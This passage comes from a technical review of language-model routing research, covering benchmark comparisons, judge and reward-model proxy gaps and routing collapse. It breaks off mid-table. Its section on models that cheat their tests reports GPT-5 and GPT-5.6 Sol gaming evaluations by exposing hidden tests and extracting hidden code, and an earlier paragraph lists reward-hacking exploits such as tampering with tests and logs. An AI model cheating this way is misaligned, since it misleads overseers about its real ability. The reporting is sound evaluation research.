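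Other routers gained much less from the same data. FrugalGPT fell slightly below the random mix, while HybridLLM and the balanced setting of GraphRouter beat that mix by less than a point. GraphRouter's most accurate setting scored 67.8% but cost $150, more than sending everything to GPT-5.

The commercial router, OpenRouter's automatic model selector, scored 49.7% on the nine datasets it could attempt and cost $82. GPT-5 scored 65.6% on the same nine and cost $107, while Qwen3-235B alone scored 57.6% for $3. OpenRouter used its own pool of models, which customers could not change. The pool included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Qwen3-235B. Requests that still failed after ten retries counted as wrong. Li and colleagues write that "widely deployed commercial routers" fail to beat a simple baseline reliably, but they tested only this one, with the pool it had in December 2025.

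### The Routing Plateau

Lu and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *The Routing Plateau*. They paired 21 routing methods with six text encoders, tuned each combination on separate validation questions, and tested them on four existing benchmarks and a new one, Nine-by-30k. They built Nine-by-30k by putting about 31,000 questions from 57 datasets to nine models. The accuracy figures below are averages over the encoders, with cost ignored.

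| Benchmark | Models | Best method | Nearest neighbour | Spread of top five | Best method's gap to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points | 11.3 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 points | 14.3 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 points | 12.7 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 points | 11.1 points |
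| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 points | 30.5 points |

The first and fifth methods differed by an average of 0.22 points. None of the differences that Lu and colleagues could test among the top five was statistically significant. Nearest-neighbour routing came first on RouterBench, third on Nine-by-30k and second on the other three benchmarks. Avengers-Pro, the winner in LLMRouterBench, was 0.2 points behind the leader on average. Even the best single combination of method and encoder fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

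These results also allow a rough estimate of the gain over the best single model. On RouterBench, two of the methods scored exactly 80.27% with several different encoders, as they would if they sent every question to the same model. If that model was the best single one, the best method gained 0.1 points over it. The same reasoning gives gains of about 1 point on Nine-by-30k and R2-Bench, 2 on CARROT/SPROUT and 6 to 7 on EmbedLLM. These estimates fit Lu and colleagues' statement that the oracle beats the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points.

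### What the routers learn

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers mainly learn which models are good on average, and little about which model will get a particular question right. To test this, they separated out the questions that few models answered correctly. On Nine-by-30k, these are the 14% of questions that at most three of the nine models got right. The routers fell 66 points short of the oracle on these questions and 7 points short on the rest. These questions accounted for 65% of the total gap, and the equivalent groups on the other benchmarks accounted for 53% to 81%.

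The routers chose much the same mix of models for these hard questions as for all questions, strongly favouring the best overall performers, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness with their 20 small models. On questions that at most three of them could answer, Avengers was right 24.6% of the time. A random choice would be right at most 15% of the time, so the router did better than chance but could not reliably find the right model.

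Some of this pattern follows from how the researchers selected the questions. If only one or two models happen to be right and nothing in the question indicates which, no router can do better than picking the model with the highest average score. The hard questions therefore show where routers lose points, but not whether a better router could use the question text to recover them.

A more direct test takes two models, one right and one wrong on the same question, and checks whether the router predicted a higher chance of success for the right one. Guessing would rank half of these pairs correctly. On Nine-by-30k, nearest-neighbour routing ranked 66.5% correctly, and the best trained router ranked 66.7% correctly. No trained router beat nearest-neighbour routing by more than 0.6 points on any of the five benchmarks.

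Although the routers' scores were similar, some pairs chose different models on up to 70% of questions. When two routers disagreed, their choices were usually both right or both wrong. In a typical pair, exactly one router was right in only 10% to 23% of the disagreements, depending on the benchmark, and each router was right in about half of those cases.

### More data and repeated samples

A lack of training data could explain these results, so Lu and colleagues expanded the Nine-by-30k training set from 23,027 to 302,371 questions, keeping the same models and test questions. They also tried using an encoder about three times as large, and fine-tuning, which adjusts the encoder itself for routing. The table shows average accuracy for eight trained routers.

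| Change | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14% | |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | 0.13 points |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56% | 0.42 points |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 points |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33% | 1.19 points |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 points |

Combining more data with fine-tuning produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, while the larger encoder added little. With all three changes, the routers still averaged 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing with the larger training set and encoder, but no fine-tuning, reached the same 69.38%.

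Chance variation between runs explains little of the oracle gap on this benchmark. Lu and colleagues collected ten new answers from every model to each of the 5,000 test questions and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of the 14.3-point gap remained. The check is inexact because it treats a model that is right six times in ten as if it were always right, and it doesn't remove a lucky guess that a model repeats every time.

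Scoring rules could also account for part of the gap. About two-thirds of the test questions were reading-comprehension and general question-answering tasks, many of them scored by how closely the answer's wording matched a reference. When nine models phrase the same correct answer differently, the oracle gets credit for whichever phrasing scores best, while a router would have to predict which model will produce it. The gap was 15.6 points on the reading-comprehension and question-answering tasks and 6.5 points in mathematics, where scoring depends less on wording.

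### Better answers and lower bills

"Routing works" can mean that a router solves more tasks than the best single model or that it solves as many for less money. A combined score can hide which of these a router has done. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, compared nine open-source and three commercial routers on 8,400 questions, ranking them mainly by such a score:

C = log₂(200 / c) / log₂(200 / 0.0044)

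score = 1.1 × A × C / (0.1 × A + C)

Here A is accuracy, c is the cost in dollars of 1,000 questions, and C is the cost score. The limits of $200 and $0.0044 are the costs of using only the most expensive model and only the cheapest, respectively. Suppose one router gets 75% right for $10 per 1,000 questions and another gets 70% right for $1. They score 0.65 and 0.67, so the less accurate router ranks higher, even though the formula gives cost only a tenth of the weight of accuracy. GPT-5, tested with its built-in router, was more accurate than the others but too expensive to come first. Each router also had its own pool of models, so the ranking compares complete products and cannot show which routing method is best.

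The evidence that trained routers lower cost at equal success is stronger than the evidence that they raise success. A router can raise success only by finding tasks that the best model would fail and another model would solve, but it can save money by finding tasks that a cheaper model would also solve. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, 10 were of the first kind and 60 were of the second, so the router had many more chances to save money than to raise success. In either case, a mistake can lose a task that the best model would have solved.

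The size of the saving depends heavily on the prices in the pool. Suppose a router correctly identifies a share s of requests that the cheap model handles as well as the expensive one, and sends the cheap model only those. If the cheap model costs a fraction c of the expensive model's price, then

saving = s × (1 − c)

With s at 40%, the saving is 20% if the cheap model costs half as much as the expensive one, and 38.4% if it costs a twenty-fifth as much. The router makes the same choices in both cases. Adding a more expensive model to the pool can therefore raise the advertised saving even if the router's predictions are no better. The saving also shrinks when the expensive model's price falls. If all the models cost the same, a router can't reduce the bill in this way, and only a gain in success would justify using one.

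LLMRouterBench provides evidence for both claims. The 31.7% saving at GPT-5's accuracy is large enough to matter to a customer, but the 2.6-point accuracy gain is smaller and depends mostly on SWE-bench. In *The Routing Plateau*, the estimated gains were 2 points or less on four of the five benchmarks. Shihab and colleagues also found small, uncertain gains with small models.

### Pools of specialised models

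A router should be able to raise success more when its models have different strengths, as LLMRouterBench's small models do. Qwen2.5-Coder passed 76% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while Qwen3-8B, the best single model overall, passed 55%. Qwen3-8B was far ahead in mathematics. The Avengers router matched Qwen2.5-Coder's 76% on MBPP and stayed close to Qwen3-8B in most mathematics tests. The largest estimated gain in *The Routing Plateau* came from EmbedLLM, which has by far the biggest pool, with 112 models.

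Adding models has diminishing returns, however. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's accuracy improved most as the pool grew from a few models to a moderate number, and that a small pool of the models with the highest average accuracy could beat a larger random one. They measured only the oracle, so they did not show that a real router would benefit equally.

Today's strongest coding models differ less in which tasks they solve. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) replayed several kinds of learned router on published results from three software-repair benchmarks. None solved more tasks than the strongest model by more than chance could explain. The strongest model had typically also solved 94% of the tasks that weaker models solved on SWE-bench Verified, 91% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 77% on SWE-bench Pro. The overlap was still 90% to 93% in pools of one leading model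 from each laboratory.

The 77% overlap on SWE-bench Pro leaves some room for improvement, although luck in a single run may explain some of the tasks that only a weaker model solved. In LLMRouterBench's similar result on SWE-bench, Avengers-Pro scored 35.2%, essentially the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 35.3%. It beat GPT-5 by using models that were better at software repair, not by combining their strengths to solve more tasks than Claude could.

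### Starting the task before choosing

Most of the routers in these comparisons receive only the text of the request. Two bug reports can look alike even though one needs a one-line correction and the other needs changes throughout the program. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a cheap model work on the problem for three turns before routing it. In those turns, the model typically opens files, runs tests and looks for the fault. A language model with seven billion parameters then uses the record of those turns to predict whether the cheap model will succeed. If the prediction is above a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, an expensive model starts again from the original request.

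Suppose half of a set of similar-looking bug reports are easy and half are hard. The cheap model always solves the easy ones and never the hard ones, while the expensive model solves 80% of both. If the router can't tell them apart, it does best by sending everything to the expensive model, which solves 80%. If the router can tell them apart after three turns, it can leave the easy ones to the cheap model. The two models then solve 90% between them, and the expensive model is used half as often.

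Son and colleagues prove a general version of this, that an ideal router given the record of the first few turns as well as the request can never do worse than one given only the request. The reasoning is the same as for the pre-answer gain, but the proof ignores the cost of obtaining the extra information. Every request that goes to the expensive model also incurs the cost of the cheap model's three turns, so running the cheap model first could be worse value if most requests need the expensive one. A trained router can also make wrong predictions from the record.

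The experiments count those turns. Son and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive model and paired it with either GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2. They scored each router by its success across all levels of spending, where 1 means matching the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek, the router scored 0.780, which was 0.153 higher than the same router reading only the request. For both pairs, it beat the strongest request-only router by at least 0.12. At some thresholds, it solved slightly more tasks than Gemini alone. The comparison with the request-only version changes only the router's input, so it is good evidence that reading partial work helps with this kind of task, but the experiments cover only two pairs with the same expensive model.

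*Scrouting* describes a different way to inspect a task before routing it. SuperScout, a system built by NS and colleagues at the company SuperAGI, uses a seven-billion-parameter model to explore the software repository. The model writes roughly a page of notes on the relevant files and may include a test that it claims reproduces the bug. The system runs that test in isolation and deletes the claim if it is false. The router uses the task's text and the exploring model's internal state to predict each of four stronger models' chances of success. It then chooses the cheapest one with a predicted chance of at least 30% and gives it the notes.

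On 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SuperScout solved 159 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, solved 158. SuperScout cost $0.23 per solved task, including the exploration, about 82% less than Claude's $1.27. A sample of 266 tasks is too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points in success rate.

NS and colleagues also tested the system without its router, sending every task to the cheapest of the four models with the same notes. This version tied with the full system, so the notes produced the saving and the router added nothing measurable. In a separate test on about 100 tasks, the notes appeared to help the three cheaper models and slightly hurt the strongest, but the sample was too small to establish the effect for any one model.

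The router in *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) stores the outcomes of earlier coding tasks and uses them to update its choices as new tasks arrive. This could help when the models or the work change, but the router would need a reliable verdict on each completed task, which many deployed systems don't have.

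## When the router's score stops tracking quality

A router trained on scores from a judge or a reward model learns which model will score well on a request. A model can score well because its answer is better or because the judge makes a mistake in its favour, and the training data don't distinguish the two cases. The reported score can therefore rise while the answers get worse.

### The proxy gap

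Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap of an answer as its true value minus the score it receives. A router chooses a model before there is an answer to score, so what matters for routing is each model's average gap on a kind of request:

proxy gap = true success rate − measured score

If a model gets 80% of billing questions right and the judge passes 70% of its answers to them, the gap is 10 points. A negative gap means the score overstates the model's accuracy.

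The argument that routing on a proxy can lower quality runs as follows:

1. Leaving cost aside, a router sends each request to the model with the highest predicted score.
2. A model's score is its true success rate minus its proxy gap.
3. Proxy gaps differ between models.
4. So the router favours models with low or negative gaps, and will sometimes pick one over a model that does better work.

Only the claim that gaps differ between models needs evidence, because the rest follows from the definitions and from how a selector works. If every model had the same gap, the gap would cancel out of every comparison, and the router would make the same choices as it would using the true success rates.

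The argument doesn't show that quality must fall, since the model with the most inflated score may also be the best one. If the router picks model B over model A because B scores higher, the true success it loses by not choosing A must be smaller than the difference between their gaps. With a judge whose gaps differ by 2 points between models, the router can lose at most 2 points of success, compared with up to 20 points if the gaps differ by 20.

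This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of such failures as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. A router's failure is mainly regressional, meaning that picking the highest score selects for errors in the score as well as for quality, even when nobody is trying to fool the judge.

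Lai and colleagues propose averaging over repeated runs, which reduces the gaps caused by chance but doesn't help when a judge overrates the same model on every run.

### A judge that reverses the order of two models

Suppose model A is right 82% of the time and model B 74%. The judge accepts 75% of A's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. It is more lenient with B, perhaps because B writes longer and more confident explanations, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 requests, the results are:

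| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 820 | 740 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 615 | 666 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 260 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 9 | 78 |
| **Measured score** | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| **True success rate** | 82% | 74% |
| **Proxy gap** | 19.6 points | −0.4 points |

A router trained on these scores would move all the traffic from A to B. The score would rise by 12 points and quality would fall by 8. Moving only half the traffic would raise the score by 6 points and lower quality by 4.

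Checking the judge on the new traffic would not reveal the error in A's score, because A no longer handles any requests. B's measured score is almost exactly right, since the 78 wrong answers that the judge accepts nearly balance the 74 right ones it rejects. An operator who had experts grade a sample of B's answers would find a success rate close to the reported 74.4% and might conclude that the judge was accurate.

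Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula behind the table. If θ is a model's true success rate, then

measured score = a × θ + b × (1 − θ)

where a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (one minus its specificity). If a and b are the same for every model, the better model always gets the higher score, provided that a is larger than b. The judge then only shrinks the differences between models, by a factor of a − b. With A's acceptance rates for both models, A would score 62.4% and B 56.8%. With B's rates for both, the scores would be 79.2% and 74.4%. The order reverses in the example only because the judge treats the two models differently.

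Shrinking the measured advantage can still lead to a bad choice if the router also weighs cost. Suppose A costs more than B, and the cost weight is set so that the router chooses A only if it is at least 6.7 points better. A's true advantage is 8 points, so the router should choose A. But a judge that applied A's acceptance rates to both models would measure an advantage of 5.6 points, and the router would choose B.

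The formula also works in reverse. If experts grade a sample of answers that the judge has already graded, they can estimate a and b, and then

θ = (measured score − b) / (a − b)

The formula gives (0.624 − 0.05) / 0.70, or 82%, for A and (0.744 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 74%, for B. The experts have to estimate the acceptance rates separately for each model. If they pooled the graded answers from the example, a would average 0.82 and b 0.20, and the formula would put A at 68% and B at 88%. That would widen B's false lead from 12 points to 19.

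Such corrections take a lot of expert grading. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and experts must grade about 200 answers to bring the 95% confidence interval below 10 points. When they corrected the scores of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena votes, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to settle an 8-point difference between two models. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time before its corrected score can be more precise than a score from the same amount of expert grading without the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

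### Evidence that judges treat models differently

Error rates as high as those in the example do occur. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that when judges compared answers from Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 74%, and another had 67% and 47%. However, these error rates differ between judges, while the argument about routing depends on one judge making different errors for different models.

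Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the stored answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and marked them against the answers of one model, the judge, instead of the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. The overrating happens because models often make the same mistakes. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some judges also substantially overrated other models from their own company.

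Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right. A stronger model gets the same 80 right, plus 10 more. It agrees with the judge on those 80 and on about 6 of the 10 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 86% although its true accuracy is 90%. A weaker model gets only 60 questions right, all among the judge's 80. It agrees with the judge on those 60 and on about 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 72%. The stronger model's measured lead is 14 points instead of the true 30, so a router that weighs cost would use it too rarely.

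Matching letters is a crude way to judge answers. A judge that reads the whole explanation may identify a right answer even when it would have chosen a different option itself, but irrelevant features such as length and style can also affect its judgement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judges' preference for longer answers varied by model family, so a correction tuned on one provider's models may not work for another's.

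A judge may also favour answers like its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had several models rank answers to medical questions and compared each judge's ranking of an answer with the other judges' rankings of it. Because all the judges rank the same text, this comparison separates bias from quality. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of rankings, yet Qwen still placed them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text. Counting how often each judge votes for its own model family would be misleading, since a family's answers may win because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out.

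Rewriting the judge's instructions may not solve the problem either. Wahi revised a code-quality judge over six rounds. In four of them, Wahi changed the content of the grading criteria and made no progress. The only improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. Wahi concludes that a judge's approval should never override a failed deterministic check, such as a test.

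### A judge and an answer key on the same answers

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (May 2026), Garg and Sagtani measured how such errors affect routing. They gave each of 51,689 requests to all four models they tested from Google's Gemma 4 family. About 60% of the requests came from two sets without an answer key, ShareGPT (conversations) and Alpaca (general instructions). Most of the rest came from MMLU and MedQA, and 420 were programming exercises.

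A judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points, and only a 2 counted as success. For MMLU and MedQA, the researchers also compared the letter that each model chose with the answer key:

| Model | MMLU: judge | MMLU: key | MedQA: judge | MedQA: key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (2 billion parameters) | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| E4B (4 billion) | 47.3% | 62.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 26B-A4B (26 billion) | 54.5% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 78.4% |
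| 31B (31 billion) | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

On MMLU, the judge underrated every model, and the best ones most. The proxy gap was about 11 points for the smallest model and 24 for the largest. On MedQA, the judge underrated the two smaller models by 5 and 8 points but overrated the two larger ones by about 6. Garg and Sagtani explain that the larger models wrote confident, well-organised medical prose, which the judge gave full marks even when the chosen answer was wrong.

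The judge was the 26B-A4B model, so it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. Its errors on its own answers are very close to its errors on the 31B model's, which gives no sign that it graded itself differently. But both are Gemma models, so this comparison can't rule out a preference for Gemma answers. Garg and Sagtani list the overlap between the judge and the graded models as a limitation and recommend a judge from a different family.

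The judge and the key put the four models in the same order on both tests, so a router that ignored cost and chose one model for each test would choose correctly with either measure. But the judge's scores misstate the gaps between models, which matters once the router considers cost. On MMLU, the largest model beats the smallest by 28.9 points according to the key, but by only 15.9 according to the judge. If an operator would pay for the largest model only for a gain of at least 20 points, the judge's scores would lead the router to use the smallest one. On MedQA, the judge's scores overstate the gap, at 50.7 points compared with the key's 40.4, so a router could spend too much.

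Garg and Sagtani also limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, which cut off 65% and 57% of answers, respectively. The judge usually gave a truncated answer 0 or 1. Many of the truncated MMLU answers must already have stated their letter, because the program that extracted the letters failed on only 5% to 12% of MMLU answers. Much of the judge's apparent severity on MMLU may therefore come from the length limit rather than a preference for certain styles. Garg and Sagtani recommend limits that cut off fewer than 5% of answers.

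The other problem was that some answers discussed the question without naming a letter, or named it in a way the program couldn't read. This happened most often with the smallest model, at 12.4% of its MMLU answers, compared with 5.4% for the largest. The scores based on the key leave these answers out, which raises the smallest model's score more than the largest's. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, the smallest model's MMLU score would fall from 53.2% to 46.6% and the largest's from 82.1% to 77.7%. The judge would still underrate the largest model by far more than the smallest.

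Garg and Sagtani's routing advice may rest on a distorted comparison. They also tested Llama 3.1, an older model family from Meta, and suggest sending knowledge questions to its 70-billion-parameter model. The judge gave that model 81.0% on MMLU and the largest Gemma model 58.3%. But the Gemma model scores 82.1% against the answer key, and the paper reports no answer-key score for Llama. The Llama model may really be better, or its answers may have fitted the length limit or the judge's criteria more often. It also answered only a sample of the questions.

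### How the judge's errors reach the router

To train a router, Garg and Sagtani labelled each request with the smallest model that earned full marks. If the 31B model chooses the right letter but the judge withholds full marks, the label is no longer evidence that a larger model would have helped. The smallest model earned full marks on 50.3% of all requests, and no model did on 17.0%.

The training data came only from Alpaca, where the smallest model was the label for 79.3% of 12,000 requests. Because the labels were so lopsided, the routers sent nearly everything to the smallest model, a training failure called routing collapse. In one case, a MedQA question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The smallest model answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents, while two larger models answered correctly.

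Alpaca has no answer key, so Garg and Sagtani couldn't tell how many of its labels were wrong. They measured the judge's errors on MMLU and MedQA, but used those questions only for testing, so those errors did not enter the training labels. They estimate that better labels and a different training objective could recover 13 to 17 points on knowledge questions, but this is a projection, because they report no router trained on labels from the answer key. Their measurements are good evidence that a judge's errors differ between models and between subjects, but weaker evidence of how much those errors worsen a trained router's performance.

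### A router that works well on a reward model's scores

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, make the best case for routing on a proxy. They had five Llama and Gemma models each answer 4,000 prompts 32 times. The prompts were split equally among programming, mathematics, instruction-following and general chat. A reward model scored every answer, and the average of a model's 32 scores on a prompt was its expected reward for that prompt. For each model, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts this average from the prompt's embedding.

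Developers train reward models to compare answers to the same prompt, so all the scores for one prompt may be higher than those for another for no meaningful reason. This shift does not affect the choice of model, because it cancels out just as an equal proxy gap does, but it could have made the scores impossible to predict. The predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation between prompts for one reward model and 22% to 45% for the other two. They were much worse within some subjects. For one combination of answering model and reward model, the mathematics predictions were less accurate than assigning every prompt the average score.

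The router picks the model with the highest predicted reward minus λ times its cost, using model size as a proxy for cost. With all three reward models, it offered a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model. It also beat a shuffled version of itself, which used each model as often as the router did but assigned prompts at random, so the router must have learned something about which prompts suit which models. With two of the reward models, it also beat a policy that was given each prompt's category and used the model with the best record in that category. With the third, that policy did slightly better at one level of spending.

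These results all measure success with the same reward model that supplied the training labels. Hasanaliyev and colleagues report regret, which is the expected reward of the best model for a prompt minus that of the model the router chose. Low regret shows that the router picks models that score highly, but if the reward model overrates long answers, a router that learns to pick long-winded models will also have low regret.

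Another test used verified outcomes. Four Llama and Qwen models answered 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and each answer scored 1 if it matched the key and 0 if it did not. The same method again beat the other routers and performed nearly as well as the policy that was given each question's subject. This shows that the method works when the labels are sound, but not that a router trained on a reward model's scores would choose models that answer correctly, because the answer key supplied both the labels and the test results. Training on the reward model's scores and testing against the key would directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using those scores.

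Even without that test, it is fairly clear that a proxy works when the models' gaps are similar, or at least small compared with the differences in quality that the router relies on. A reward model could easily meet this condition when one model writes working code and another doesn't, but it is less likely to when two strong models differ mainly in style.

### Choosing a model and training one

Reward hacking happens when training pushes a model towards answers that score well but are not what its developers wanted. Wang and colleagues group the exploits by their target. A model can learn to pad its answers, invent plausible reasoning, appeal to the judge's biases, or tamper with the tests and logs. They warn that verifiers are vulnerable too, because a lucky guess can pass a check on the final answer.

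Routing and training both select for a high score, but training can do more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| How often the model gives it before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |

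Before training, the score looks useful because it correctly ranks answer 1 above answer 2, and the misleading answer 3 hardly ever appears. Training only to maximise the score will make the model give answer 3 every time. This will raise the score from 0.552 to 0.640 but lower average acceptability from 0.743 to 0.40.

A router can't change how often a model gives each answer. Suppose it can choose between the untrained model and another that gives answer 3 in 20% of cases and each of the other two in 40%. The second model has the higher average score, 0.568, so the router chooses it, and acceptability drops from 0.743 to 0.680. Training lowered acceptability in the same way, but by much more. A router's quality on any request can't fall below that of the worst model in the pool, and it can't introduce an exploit that no model in the pool already uses.

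This limit applies to routers that only choose between models. Router-R1 and Uno-Orchestra also write text, such as instructions to other models or final answers. They learn to do this by reinforcement learning, so they could develop new exploits as any other trained model could. A pool can also get worse if developers add models trained to score well with the judge the router relies on.

### Models that cheat their tests

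Using a verifier removes the judge's opinion from the score, but a proxy gap can remain. Faulty tests can favour some models over others, and so can cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of software-repair tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cheating can therefore produce different proxy gaps in models tested on the same tasks, even when the models were all released in the same year.

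In June 2026, METR (2026) found that cheating made one model's ability almost impossible to measure. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some submissions, Sol included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depends on what to do with those attempts:

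| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

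Sol's rank against its rivals also depends on the scoring rule. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that Sol ranks below Claude Mythos Preview, which had earlier reached at least 16 hours, under one rule and far above it under another. The Mythos figure is uncertain too, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating counts as failure.

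METR did not test a router, so what follows for routing is an inference. An outcome table that records every passed test as a 1 would count Sol's cheating as success, and a router trained on it could prefer Sol to a model that does more honest work. The router could also learn where cheating succeeds. Suppose 40 of 100 repair tasks come from projects where an agent can find the hidden tests:

| | 40 tasks with exposed tests | 60 other tasks | Total |
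|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model: solved | 24 | 46 | 70 |
| Cheating model: solved | 20 | 42 | 62 |
| Cheating model: passed by cheating | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If the router can recognise those projects, it will send their 40 tasks to the cheating model, which passes 35 of them, and the other 60 to the honest one. Its score will be 81%, compared with 70% for the honest model alone, but only 66 of the tasks will have a genuine solution. The router has done what its developers trained it to do, which is to learn that one model does unusually well on a certain kind of project, but it has learned nothing about the cheating behind those results.

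Counting detected cheating as failure would remove those 15 passes, and the router would send all the tasks to the honest model. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating is riskier. METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that way. In the example, the cheating model would be left with 20 successes in 25 attempts on the exposed projects, and this 80% rate would make it look better than it is, compared with the honest model's 60%. Counting cheating as failure can still underrate a model that would have solved the task honestly if the prompt had ruled out the shortcut. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a rate measured in testing may not hold for the prompts an operator uses.

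## How reward design can send everything to one model

Routing collapse means that a trained router sends nearly all requests to one model, whatever the requests contain. It can happen even when every outcome in the training data is recorded correctly, because developers have to turn those outcomes into labels or rewards, and some ways of doing so make one model the safe choice on every request.

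Collapse onto one model is the best policy if the router can't distinguish between requests, or if one model is the best value on all of them. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of easy and hard requests, a predictor that couldn't distinguish them would predict a 0.625 chance of success for the cheap model and 0.885 for the expensive one on every request. The selector would then send everything to the expensive model at any cost weight λ below about 0.22, and everything to the cheap one above it. A router that could distinguish them would split the traffic at any λ between about 0.02 and 0.36. Within that range, collapse either overspends on easy requests or fails more often on hard ones.

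### Collapse onto the cheapest model and onto the strongest

Routers usually collapse onto the cheapest model because each training label is the cheapest model that succeeded. With two models, a router trained on such labels gains by choosing the expensive one only for kinds of query where it is the label more than half the time. The routers in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* collapsed in this way, and control routers trained on random features or shuffled labels confirmed that the skewed labels were the cause.

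A router collapses onto the strongest model because its reward is the same for any success, whichever model produces it. Both models solve 60 of the 100 tasks in the earlier table. Moving those tasks to the cheap model would give the router no extra reward, although they account for most of the possible saving.

### Overpaying when the budget is generous

Lai and Ye reported in *When Routing Collapses* (2026) that many published routers increasingly choose the strongest model as the budget grows. They attributed this to a mismatch between training and use. The routers learn to predict a score for each model, but the choice depends only on which score is highest, so a small prediction error can change which model is chosen.

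The revised paper, *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), changes the diagnosis and renames the problem "strong-model over-selection under loose budgets". On RouterBench, an oracle needed GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions, but several trained routers sent nearly all questions to GPT-4 once the budget allowed. On MMR-Bench, which includes images, two different routers had the same peak score and needed exactly the strongest model's cost to match its performance, as would happen if both sent it every question.

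The budget in these tests caps the cost of each request. The router discards any model whose predicted cost exceeds the cap, then picks the highest-scoring remaining model regardless of price. On the easy request from the earlier example, the expensive model's predicted chance of success is 0.97 and the cheap one's is 0.95. Once the cap is high enough to allow the expensive model, the router chooses it and pays ten times as much for two percentage points of predicted success. If both models would have answered correctly, the extra money gains nothing. On 94.7% of RouterBench questions, at least two models with different costs did acceptably well.

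Random prediction errors can't explain the drift, because they should favour the cheaper of two equally good models as often as the more expensive one. Lai and colleagues tested this with artificial scores. When they added only random noise, the more expensive model won about 50% of the time. When they also gave each model a small bonus that rose with its average ability, the more expensive model won 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Assigning the same bonuses to models at random brought the figure back to about 50%.

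They then split the scores of real routers into each model's average score over all questions and the remainder that varies with the question. The table shows how often each type of router favoured the more expensive model when a cheaper one did equally well.

| Type of router | Full score | Average only | Remainder only |
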